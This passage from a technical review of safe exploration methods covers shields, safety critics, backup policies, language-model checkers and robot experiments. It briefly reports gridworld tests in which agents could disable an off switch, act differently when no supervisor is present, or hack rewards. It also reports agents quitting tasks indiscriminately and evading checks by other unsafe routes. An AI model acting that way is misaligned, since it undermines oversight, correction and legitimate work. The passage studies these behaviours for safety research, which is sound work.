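chance of failure ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and δ limits how far one update can move the policy. ε_C is the largest change in risk that the new policy brings in any state. With the experiments' settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. Even an ε_C of 0.001 adds 1.4 to a limit on a probability, unless the critic's pessimism cancels it. Like ProSh's error bound, it guarantees least when the critic is new.

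In the car task, the researchers gave every agent a small amount of outside data, 1,000 recorded steps that they had labelled by hand as safe or unsafe. All the agents then failed less often, and the agent with the conservative critic improved the most.

### Comparing each action with a backup policy

A critic that rejects actions above a fixed risk cut-off gives no guidance in states where every action exceeds it. For example, with a cut-off of 0.1, it rejects every action in a state where the safest one has a risk of 0.9. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, raise this objection to conservative critics and to Recovery RL, a related method. Their method, SAILR, compares each action with what a backup policy would do.

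The backup policy μ has to be safe from the starting position, but it doesn't have to be any good at the task. For a moving robot, it could simply brake. Q̄(*s*, *a*) is the estimated risk of taking action *a* and then following the backup policy, and Q̄(*s*, μ) is the risk of following it immediately. The check intervenes if

Q̄(*s*, *a*) − Q̄(*s*, μ) > η

Suppose η is 0.08 and the agent proposes to accelerate. If accelerating has a risk of 0.12 and braking has a risk of 0.02, the difference of 0.10 exceeds η, so the robot brakes. If accelerating has a risk of 0.91 and braking has a risk of 0.90, the check lets the agent accelerate, because braking would reduce the risk by only 0.01.

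After an intervention, the backup policy controls the robot, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the episode ended with a penalty when the agent proposed the unsafe action. The agent can use any ordinary learning algorithm on these records, without a Lagrange multiplier. It has to learn to avoid interventions to earn the most reward.

This is also why the final policy can be safe without the check. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy for the altered records never triggers an intervention, as long as every state has at least one action that the check allows. A policy that never triggers the check behaves the same when someone removes it. For a policy that falls short of the best by ε, the chance of failure without the check is at most

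Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

where σ allows for errors in the estimated risk. The threshold alone can make this limit useless. With η at 0.08 and γ at 0.99, the middle term is at least 8, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

The requirement that some action is always allowed is easy to overlook. For example, an agent might choose between a safe road that earns nothing and a road that earns 1 point but then leads to a state where the check blocks every action, with a penalty of 0.5. The second road is worth 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, so the agent learns to take it. The check prevents an accident in every training episode, but without it the agent has an accident every time.

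In one experiment, a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, had to keep part of its body between two heights. One version of the check predicted the height only one step ahead and ended the episode if the prediction fell outside a slightly narrower range. The agent had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe when the researchers removed the check. The researchers think this check sometimes left the agent with no allowed action. An agent trained with a check that planned 16 steps ahead was also safe after they removed the check.

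### What the learned version of SAILR needed

The half-cheetah's checks used a model of the robot instead of being learned. Wagener and colleagues tested a learned check on a simpler robot, a point that earned reward for moving quickly around a circle with a radius of 5 while staying within 2.5 of the centre line. Its backup policy was to brake. They trained networks to predict the risk of each action. To be cautious, they used the higher of two predictions for the proposed action and the lower of two for the backup.

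Over ten seeds, SAILR with the learned check had fewer violations during training, higher rewards and a safer final policy than three other methods: Constrained Policy Optimization, a Lagrangian method, and the same Lagrangian method with a conservative safety critic. On the half-cheetah, with eight seeds, the model-based checks reduced violations by orders of magnitude compared with the same three methods. All three of those methods had some safety mechanism of their own.

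Before training began, the researchers collected data for the learned check from 10 million combinations of states and actions, five times the 2 million steps of the training itself. The combinations were spread evenly over the whole range of states and actions. For each one, the researchers placed the simulated robot in the state, took the action, and recorded how safely the robot could then brake. Collecting this data takes only computing time in a simulator, but a physical robot would repeatedly have to start close to danger.

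The check also learned from a signal that rose gradually as the robot approached the boundary, so it could learn from near misses as well as failures. When Wagener and colleagues used a signal that only marked failures, the learned version no longer combined safe training with a high final reward. Of the three versions they tried on this robot, only the one with an exact model did. A version whose model used half the robot's true mass had more and more violations as training went on, and its learning became unstable.

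### Learning how likely each danger is

Engineers often know what could go wrong but not how likely it is. For example, a map may show the squares from which a robot on a wet floor can slip into a hole, but not the probability of slipping. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The agent is given every possible result of each action and learns the probabilities while it trains.

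The program counts how often each action has led to each result and calculates a range for every probability. It computes a shield from these ranges and repeats the process every 1,000 episodes. Like Pranger and Könighofer's shield, this one compares each action's risk with a threshold, here a 5 per cent chance of a violation within 100 steps. If no action is safe enough, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

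The designers must choose which end of the risk range the shield uses. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield uses 30 and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10 and allows it. The main experiments used a robust shield.

Ranges with a statistical guarantee narrow slowly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the margin on either side of the estimate after *n* attempts is

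√( ln(2 / δ) / (2*n*) )

where δ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong. If the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the designers accept a 10 per cent chance that any range is wrong, δ is 0.0001 for each. Before a robust shield could conclude that an action's immediate risk is below 5 per cent, the agent would have to try it about 2,000 times in the same state without an accident. Brorholt and colleagues therefore used a faster estimate without this guarantee as their default. The guaranteed version sometimes never became precise enough to be useful.

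A cautious shield can also prevent its own improvement. It blocks untested actions along with dangerous ones, so the agent never collects the data that would show which untested actions are safe. To avoid this, the researchers let 5 per cent of the agent's actions bypass the shield. For these, the agent chooses at random from all possible actions, including ones the shield already rates as dangerous.

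### How close the learned shield came to the true model

Brorholt and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no shield but received a penalty for violations, and with one whose shield used the true probabilities. The gap between the two other agents shows how much a learned shield could achieve. In five small worlds, they repeated every run 100 times, which is far more than is usual in this field.

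In most of the worlds, the agent with the learned shield had about as many violations during training as the agent with the true probabilities. The paper shows these totals only as curves. If the agent with the true probabilities also let random actions bypass its shield, some of the similarity may come from violations that neither shield could have prevented.

This safety can reduce the reward that the final policy earns. In one environment, the agent has to visit a series of checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The later checkpoints are riskier but give more reward.

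| Agent | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Shield with true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The agent with the learned shield was as safe as the agent with the true probabilities, but it earned less than half the reward. The agent without a shield earned the most reward and almost always fell in, despite the penalty.

The learned shield was weakest at the start. During the first 1,000 episodes every action looked unsafe, so it mostly used its fallback rule. The first update often changed the allowed actions so much that the agent's reward dropped in three of the worlds, and the agent needed time to adapt.

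Updating more often didn't solve the problem. In a world where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5 to 9.7 per cent. Early updates rely on little data, and each one can force the agent to learn a new route.

The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In another world, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and follows its choice for 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes when the shield looked 75 steps ahead, and in none when it looked 100 steps ahead. The designers had to choose how far ahead the shield looked, because the agent couldn't learn this from its counts.

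Caution didn't always make the final policy safer either. In an aircraft task, the agent with a robust shield settled on the first acceptable route it found. The shield rated this route as safer than the others because it had more data about it. A better route may have existed, but the shield kept the agent away from it because its estimates for that route had wide ranges. An optimistic shield let the agent try more routes.

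### Learning a model before training

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does most of the learning for its check before the agent starts to explore. It first trains a group of networks on a million recorded steps to predict how each action changes the state. The networks then stay fixed while the agent learns its task, and a barrier check like that of Yang and colleagues uses the networks' predictions in place of a known model.

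The check requires

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − α) *h*(current state)

where *h* is the barrier function, as before. Suppose a robot may move at up to 2 metres per second and is moving at 1.5. If *h* is the remaining 0.5 and α is 0.2, *h* has to be at least 0.4 after the next step, so the robot may speed up to 1.6. If the predictions are uncertain by 0.1, the check should allow a predicted speed of only 1.5. The program corrects actions by projection. If no action meets the requirement, it allows a violation of the requirement but keeps it as small as possible.

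The safety margin uses the average noise that the networks predict and leaves out how much they disagree. Disagreement is often the best sign that the agent has entered a state unlike any in the recorded data, where a learned model is most likely to be wrong. The published formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state. For a speed limit, this would lower the predicted speed and make the check more lenient, so the program presumably applies the margin differently.

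Narava and colleagues tested three simulated walking and running robots that earned reward for moving fast but had to stay below a speed limit. They trained the robots for a million steps with each of five seeds. *CAPSULE* had fewer violations than three constrained methods, two of them Lagrangian, all with a cost limit of zero. One Lagrangian method earned more reward than *CAPSULE* on two robots by breaking the speed limit more often.

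These results are weaker evidence about exploration than the setting suggests. The researchers counted violations in ten evaluation episodes after each policy update and did not report a total for the training steps. They also did not test an agent without the check, so the experiment can't show how many violations the check prevented. The count leaves out any violations during the million recorded steps, which is as many steps as the agent took in all of its training.

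How well a pretrained check works also depends on the particular run that trained it. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, first trained a safety policy only to avoid failure. A second policy then learned to reach different goals, and learned critics returned control to the safety policy when the risk became too high. The agent explored without a mistake with one of the safety policies but made many with another. An experimenter who used a single safety policy for every seed would miss this variation. Yun and colleagues likewise used a shared recovery policy, so their results could not show any differences between copies.

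### Searching the policy for unsafe choices

The methods so far judge an action once the agent has reached a state and proposed it. Another approach is to search the policy for bad decisions before the agent reaches the states where it would make them. In *Introspection Learning* (2019), Serrano and Warren use a solver, a program that looks for inputs meeting a set of conditions, to find states in which a policy network would choose a given action. In the lava grid, an engineer could use the solver to look for squares beside the lava where the policy would step into it. The agent can then learn from these squares without visiting them.

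This avoids the need for accidents, but someone has to describe the dangerous situations first. The solver may also return states that could never occur, and time spent correcting the policy there is wasted. Serrano and Warren reported faster training and policies more robust to safety constraints. A robust final policy may have violated constraints many times during training, so this is only indirect evidence about exploration.

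*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that penalizes an agent when its policy breaks safety rules. Engineers write the rules, which link situations to forbidden actions, such as "if an obstacle is close ahead, don't move forward". A verification step measures how far the policy breaks these rules near an unsafe state, and the penalty is proportional to the result. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one can discourage the policy from moving forward before the agent has hit anything.

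Their agents visited significantly fewer unsafe states than agents trained with other safe learning methods. This result comes closer to measuring safe exploration than the robustness of a finished policy does. But like any penalty, their method can't block an unsafe action that the agent still proposes.

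## Experiments with language models as the checker

A learned check needs accidents, recorded data or a simulator to learn what is dangerous. A language model's training text already describes many hazards, so the model can learn that lava is harmful without a robot entering it. In the lava grid, a program could describe the map, the agent's square and the proposed move in words, then ask the model whether the move is safe. The model would still have to work out where the move leads, which is harder than recognizing that lava is harmful.

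### Three roles for the model

Researchers have given language models three different roles that are easy to confuse:

| Role | Who acts | Who judges | What changes during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | a separate agent | a language model | the agent's policy |
| Self-review | a language model | the same model | nothing, or only written notes |
| Trained verification | a language model | the same model | the model's own weights |

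Only a veto is directly relevant to exploration during training, because it can stop a learning agent before it acts. In self-review, the model's weights stay fixed, so there is no training run in which the check could prevent accidents. Trained verification does change the weights, but the model is trained on written answers that nobody carries out. Both still provide evidence about how well a language model recognises danger, an ability that a veto would depend on.

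A veto would also be slow. A training run of a million steps needs at least a million judgements, and at one second each they would take more than 11 days. Asking the model only every few steps saves time but leaves the steps in between unchecked.

### A vision-language model without a veto

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, paired a learning agent with a model that could influence it but not veto its actions. They used CLIP, a model from 2021 that measures how well an image matches a caption. The agent steered a simulated car using numerical sensor readings. In the main tests, CLIP compared an image of the scene after every fourth step with two groups of captions, one describing desirable states and the other describing dangerous ones, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Each comparison gave a score between 0 and 1.

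The score for desirable states added a bonus to the reward:

reward + 0.1 × κ × desirable score

Here κ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the image favours one group of captions over the other. The score for dangerous states went into the update of the Lagrange multiplier, where Tetteh and Fleming replaced the excess over the budget, J_C − β, with

(J_C − β) + 0.01 × (average danger score − 0.5)

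In the researchers' runs on a simulated racetrack, the average danger score was 0.624, so the new term added about 0.001, while the cost typically differed from the budget by about 15. When they replayed their training logs without the new term, the multiplier changed by at most 0.0004. CLIP therefore influenced the agent almost entirely through the bonus. Even with a larger weight, the term could not have shown when danger arose, because it averages scores over thousands of steps.

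The researchers compared agents with and without CLIP in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and in Bullet Safety-Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks. All agents used the same Lagrangian method with a cost budget of 25. The next table shows the share of test episodes that ended in a catastrophe, meaning a cost above 100.

| Task | Runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
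|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Safety-Gym | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The only clear improvement was on MetaDrive Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest map. Nine of the ten seeds had fewer catastrophes with CLIP. But some of the cars may have been safer because they did less. With CLIP, 28.6 per cent of test episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without it. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of five agents with the same settings, the catastrophe rate was 27.6 per cent rather than the first set's 19.4 per cent. On MetaDrive Easy, all three seeds did worse with CLIP, and the researchers could not explain why.

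In the Bullet test, a car had to reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box. The researchers trained agents with three random seeds for one million steps and with the same three seeds for two million, then tested every agent for 200 episodes. Four of the six matched pairs favoured CLIP, but a split at least this uneven would occur 69 per cent of the time if CLIP had no effect. Tetteh and Fleming found no detectable improvement on this task.

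These rates all describe finished policies. The costs near the end of training are closer to a measure of exploration, since the agents were still choosing some actions at random. On MetaDrive Hard, the average cost was 43.8 with CLIP and 40.9 without, so the task with the best test results showed no benefit in training. On the Bullet task, the cost after two million steps was 25.6 with CLIP and 43.0 without, but this large gap comes from three seeds and did not carry over to the tests. None of these costs include violations from earlier in training.

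Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether CLIP's scores give advance warning of a collision, which a veto would need. Using drives on a racetrack with 200 barriers, they compared the scores shortly before a collision with those at other times. They measured the chance that a random moment before a collision has a higher score than a random other moment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the danger score, this chance ranged from 0.20 to 0.45, depending on the agent and how many steps ahead they looked. The score was therefore usually lower before a collision, and a veto that relied on it would have tended to stop the car at the wrong moments. The step number alone was a better predictor, at 0.51 to 0.61.

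The researchers did not repeat this test in MetaDrive. CLIP only matches pictures with captions, so the result is weak evidence about newer models that can reason about where a car is heading.

### Reflecting on warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) studies a language model that reviews its actions after taking them. In this method, EPO-Safe, the model plans every action for an episode in advance, and a program carries them out. If a step breaks a hidden safety rule, the program marks it as dangerous without giving a reason. After three episodes, the model reads the record and writes up to ten rules for itself. These rules go into its instructions for the next round and are the only thing it carries over.

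The experiment used five worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers really want:

- **Side Effects:** a box blocks the short route to the goal, and pushing it into a corner is irreversible.
- **Off Switch:** pressing a button disables a mechanism that sometimes interrupts the agent.
- **Absent Supervisor:** crossing a certain tile always lowers the hidden score but lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present.
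- **Boat Race:** the boat should go round a track clockwise.
- **Whisky & Gold:** an item gives 5 points but makes most of the agent's later actions random.

Gallego compared EPO-Safe with a version that hid the warnings from the model. The table shows the median number of dangerous steps across three seeds in the last of three rounds.

| World | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warnings shown | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warnings hidden | Gemini 3 Flash, warnings shown | Gemini 3 Flash, warnings hidden |
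|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Off Switch | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat Race | 0 | 45 | 0 | 12 |
| Whisky & Gold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the warnings, both models had a median of zero dangerous steps in every world, although the paper's text reports this for Gemini in only four. The medians don't reflect every failure. One Gemini run had 26 dangerous steps in Boat Race. In Absent Supervisor, the program marks a step as dangerous only when the visible reward hides the penalty, so an agent that crosses the tile in front of the supervisor gets no warning. Claude's median hidden score in that world was 25, compared with 41 for the safe route.

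The model learned quickly. In one Claude run on Side Effects, the first round produced two warnings and the later rounds none. But the warnings came after the dangerous steps, so the method needs some violations to learn from, just as learning from a penalty does. Gallego acknowledges that both models already had a lot of knowledge about grid worlds and safety. Their training data may also have included descriptions of these particular worlds, which were published in 2017. An unfamiliar hazard could take many more violations to learn.

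The version without warnings got worse in Boat Race. Claude's first plan was already safe, with a hidden score of 20, but after two rounds of reflection the score fell to −10. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward at the expense of the real goal. However, the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model had not traded safety for reward.

This version also received misleading evidence. Its record showed "No safety warnings" after every episode, however many dangerous steps the plan contained, yet its instructions were to identify which actions had triggered warnings. A model whose record and instructions did not mention warnings might have kept its original plan more often.

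Reflection could correct an error only when the record contained some sign of it. In Whisky & Gold, the visible reward showed that taking the whisky was a mistake, and the models learned to avoid it with or without warnings. In Side Effects, the visible reward favoured pushing the box into the corner, and the record left out the penalty for doing so. Without warnings, the model dismissed the safe detour as inefficient.

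The warnings were still useful when some were false. When Gallego added false warnings to half of the safe steps, Claude's hidden score fell by 15 per cent on average, though by 59 per cent in Absent Supervisor. He did not test missed warnings, which he expects would do more harm.

### Judging an action before taking it

A model can also review an action before carrying it out. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of self-check on simulated household robots controlled by a model that handles images and text. In one task, the robot has to take a peach from the fridge and put it on a dirty plate. To do this safely, it must wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards.

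Anyone who builds such a check has to decide what happens after a rejection. Suppose half of a model's proposals are unsafe, its check misses 20 per cent of these and it never rejects a safe one. It may make up to three proposals, and the third runs without a check if it has rejected the first two. The chance of an unsafe action is then

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.22

where 0.4 is the chance that the check rejects a proposal. Without the check, the chance would be 0.5. If the robot did nothing after two rejections, the chance would fall to 0.14, but the robot would stand still in 16 per cent of steps. The check would also be expensive. Counting proposals and verdicts, each step would need about three calls to the model on average, compared with one call without a check.

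The example assumes that each new proposal is independent of the last. Lee and colleagues expect that a model will repeat its unsafe behaviour if it simply tries again, in which case retries would help less.

The table compares the original model with the same model checking itself. IS-Bench is a benchmark of household tasks, and Lee and colleagues made the other two test sets by changing its objects.

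| Test set | Tasks completed, no check | Tasks completed, self-check | Completed safely, no check | Completed safely, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-Bench | 65.6% | 60.7% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Extra distracting objects | 89.9% | 69.3% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Different target objects | 80.3% | 65.1% | 4.8% | 8.2% |

On IS-Bench, the self-check more than doubled the share of tasks completed safely, but 88 per cent of the completed tasks still involved a violation. The percentages match 1 safe success in 32 tasks without the check and 2 in 28 with it. If those were the real counts, the agent completed only one more task safely with the check than without it.

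With extra distracting objects, unsafe completions fell by about 21 percentage points but safe ones rose by only 0.2 points, which means the check mostly turned unsafe completions into failures. A failed task may also include a violation, so the drop in unsafe completions may overstate how much safer the robot became.

Lee and colleagues' own method did much better, safely completing 28.1 per cent of IS-Bench tasks and 46.9 per cent of those with different target objects. Unlike the self-check, it relies on formal rules and a second model. It detects a violation using the benchmark's rules, rewinds the simulator to the step that caused it, and has the second model, GPT-4o, explain the problem. The original model then proposes a safer action, and training makes it prefer this action to the unsafe one. The finished robot runs without any check. The method needs a simulator that can undo mistakes,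 since it learns from violations that the robot has already committed or was about to commit.

An agent may still fail to finish its task safely when a check blocks most of its unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on controlling the plans of language-model agents. In one study, a check blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest grade of certainty.

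### Permission to quit

An agent can also stop when it finds no safe way to continue. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The instructions were ambiguous or left out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to give Alice Smith access to a building without saying which Alice Smith.

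Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

The strict instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mere permission to quit raised safety by only 0.17. The averages hide large differences between models:

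| Model | Safety, no quitting | Safety, strict instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average for the six proprietary models and rose slightly for the open ones, most of which rarely quit. Bonagiri and colleagues think the loss was small because the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

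The evaluator must have given some credit for quitting, which also affected the results. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of its tasks and still averaged 1.03 for helpfulness. If those tasks had scored zero, the other 28 per cent would have needed to average 3.7, which is above the maximum of 3. Giving credit is reasonable when the agent quits to ask which Alice Smith the user means, but it means a small drop in helpfulness does not necessarily reflect a small drop in completed tasks.

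A high safety score also doesn't show that an agent can tell risky tasks from harmless ones. Suppose Claude 4 Sonnet had quit 72 per cent of its tasks at random, and the evaluator had given every one of these full marks for safety. Its average would have been

0.72 × 3 + 0.28 × 1.01 = 2.44

which is higher than its actual score of 2.22. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 1.93, below its actual score of 2.11. So GPT-5 must either have picked out the riskier tasks to quit or become more careful in the others, while Claude's result is compatible with indiscriminate quitting. A better test would include harmless tasks to measure false alarms, but every task in this benchmark contained a risk.

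An agent that is still learning could also quit by ending the episode or handing control to a fallback policy. It would have to quit selectively, because an agent that stops whenever it cannot rule out harm would learn almost nothing about unfamiliar situations.

### Training a model to verify its answers

In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a model that has learned to give safe answers can also recognise unsafe ones. They gave language models jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, and saved the answers. They then trained the models with examples of safe answers and with rewards for safety. Finally, they had the trained models judge their earlier answers using written safety rules.

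Safety training made the models' own answers much safer but did not make the models reliable judges. A model with 8 billion parameters became a worse judge at each stage of training, and one with 7 billion stayed close to random guessing. The verdicts treated as correct came from a third model, Llama Guard, so some of the apparent errors may be Llama Guard's mistakes.

The researchers then trained models to judge answers instead of writing them. For each prompt, a model wrote eight answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet explained whether they broke the safety rules. The model learned to reproduce about 6,000 of these explanations and verdicts. Zhang and colleagues report that it then gave safer answers itself and resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better than models trained on examples of safe answers. It was also a better starting point for further reinforcement learning.

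This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn to judge its own output, but the model learned from a stronger model's judgements. The method also has no step that blocks unsafe answers. During reinforcement learning, another model assigns a reward after each answer is complete, so an unsafe answer only earns a lower reward. Letting unsafe answers through does no harm while they are only text, but it would if the model were training with real tools.

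### Shared blind spots

A self-check is least useful when the mistake behind an unsafe action also affects the check. Suppose a model proposes an unsafe action in 5 per cent of steps and a separate checker misses 10 per cent of these, so that 0.5 per cent of steps are unsafe. Now suppose that the model checks itself, and that 60 per cent of its unsafe proposals come from misreading the scene. If it misreads the scene in the same way when it checks, it misses all of these, along with 10 per cent of the rest:

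0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

The check then misses 64 per cent of unsafe proposals, and 3.2 per cent of steps are unsafe. The model that miscounted its column and walked into the lava made this kind of mistake.

The experiments with fixed models suggest that blind spots are common but don't measure how often the actor and the checker share them. The household robots' self-check left most completed tasks unsafe, which would happen if the model missed the same hazards when acting and when checking. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the strict instructions, even though every task contained a risk. But either model might have noticed a danger and carried on anyway. The judging errors that Zhang and colleagues found show directly that a model can give safe answers without being able to recognise unsafe ones.

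There is also evidence that some unsafe actions come from failing to check for risks. With unchanged weights, GPT-5 became safer under the strict instructions, by more than random quitting could explain, so it must have been able to recognise some risks that it had previously ignored. A reminder to check can fix this kind of failure, but not one caused by a lack of knowledge. An experimenter could distinguish the two by showing a model its own unsafe proposals alongside those of a different model and comparing how many of each it misses.

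Models that reason at length already check themselves often. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed how four of them solved mathematics problems. Reflection on earlier work often made up about a third of the steps or more. For one model, Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 per cent of these reflections were rechecks of an earlier result. Between 85 and 95 per cent of the rechecks only confirmed the result. When the researchers used records of past rechecks to skip those that seemed unnecessary, the models used up to 20.3 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments models read and write) with about the same accuracy.

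A check can be useful even if it confirms most results. If 90 per cent of a model's results are correct, a perfect check will confirm 90 per cent of them. The confirmation rate also combines correct results that the model rightly confirmed with errors that it missed, and only the errors reveal a blind spot. Skipping checks that rarely change anything makes sense in mathematics, but a recheck that prevents one robot crash in a thousand steps may be worth running at every step. A record of past checks would also be of little use for predicting a rare or new danger.

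Instead of judging every step, a language model can write the safety rule once, in a formal language, for a shield to enforce. People could then inspect the rule before training starts. But the model may mistranslate the rule. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A shield would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one, and its proof would show only that the agent obeys the mistranslated rule.

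## Evidence from physical robots and frontier-model training

Almost all the agents described so far trained in simulators, where crashes do no damage and the exact position of every object is available. A check on a physical robot must rely on sensor measurements. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors take readings at different rates, each with its own noise and delay. An image can show an object's shape but not its weight or how slippery it is. The robot and its surroundings also keep moving while the robot computes. If a robot travels at 2 metres per second and its latest image is 0.1 seconds old, it may be 20 centimetres closer to a wall than its check calculates.

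Damage to a physical robot also carries over from one episode to the next, whereas a simulator can start every episode with an undamaged robot. A bent arm moves differently in later episodes, so a check trained on the straight arm may start to miss dangers. People have to supervise the robot, repair it and reset the scene, which limits how many runs researchers can do.

A simulator also records only the violations that somebody thought to program. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to clean up and replace the carton before training can continue. A rule against tipping the carton wouldn't stop the robot from crushing it or knocking over a jar behind it, and a simulated fridge without a jar wouldn't reveal the risk of knocking one over.

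### A surgical robot with a recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a learned check on a physical robot. Their agent has a task policy, trained to maximize reward without considering safety, and a recovery policy, trained only to reduce risk. A safety critic, similar to those tested in simulators, estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

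The critic learns to estimate

Q_risk(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) γ_risk E Q_risk(*s′*, *a′*)

where *c* is 1 if state *s* breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. On the robot, the discount factor γ_risk was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. If the agent's current behaviour is certain to cause a collision in five steps, the correct estimate is 0.55⁵, or 0.0503, which is just enough to trigger the recovery policy. With six steps to go, the correct estimate is 0.028, and the task policy stays in control. A higher discount factor would give earlier warnings, but in simulated mazes the researchers found that too high a value spread the estimated risk so widely that the critic could hardly tell safe places from unsafe ones.

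The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with cable-driven arms that are expensive, delicate and hard to position precisely. It had to move the tip of one arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The policies and the critic received only a small image from an overhead camera. A separate neural network used the joint positions and other readings to detect collisions, so any errors it made would have affected both the training and the violation count.

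Before training, the researchers repeatedly placed the arm at a random position and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. This gave them 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which included a violation. Planned contacts under human supervision are less dangerous than uncontrolled ones, but they are still violations. In a simulated task where a robot had to lift a block without toppling others, the method did much worse without data collected before training. Stopping the critic and recovery policy from learning during the main training reduced performance less. The method still worked well in that task with 1,000 recorded steps instead of the usual 20,000.

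On the physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with two baselines, an agent that ignored the constraint and a Lagrangian agent. They ran each algorithm three times, compared with ten times in simulation. Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer violations than either baseline. The Lagrangian agent used the same critic and recorded data, so knowledge of the hazards can't by itself explain why Recovery RL did better. The recovery policy probably helped, although it had also trained on the recorded data.

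The size of the reduction is less clear, because the researchers show violations on the robot only as curves. Their main result is a threefold improvement in

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

An agent with 29 successes and 9 violations scores 3, while one with 9 successes and 9 violations scores 1, even though the first is no safer. There were also only three runs, so a two-sided rank test could not give a p-value below 0.1 even if every Recovery RL run had fewer violations than every baseline run.

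The researchers also recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when each violation happened. In the simulated block-lifting task, it was in control for more than 95 per cent of violations, so the critic had detected the danger in those cases, though perhaps too late. On the physical robot, it was never in control during a violation, so the critic had missed every one. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where a recovery policy is hard to learn, the critic could trigger a request for human help instead. This might have helped in the simulated task, but not on the physical robot, where the critic would not have triggered a request.

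The method stores the action the task policy proposed, even when the recovery policy acted instead. When the researchers stored the executed action in the block-lifting task, the agent rarely succeeded. Krasowski and colleagues had found that this choice hardly mattered for SAC, which also trained the task policy here. The results may differ because a recovery policy can stay in control for many steps, which leaves the task policy with little experience of its own proposals.

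### Language models that reach real systems

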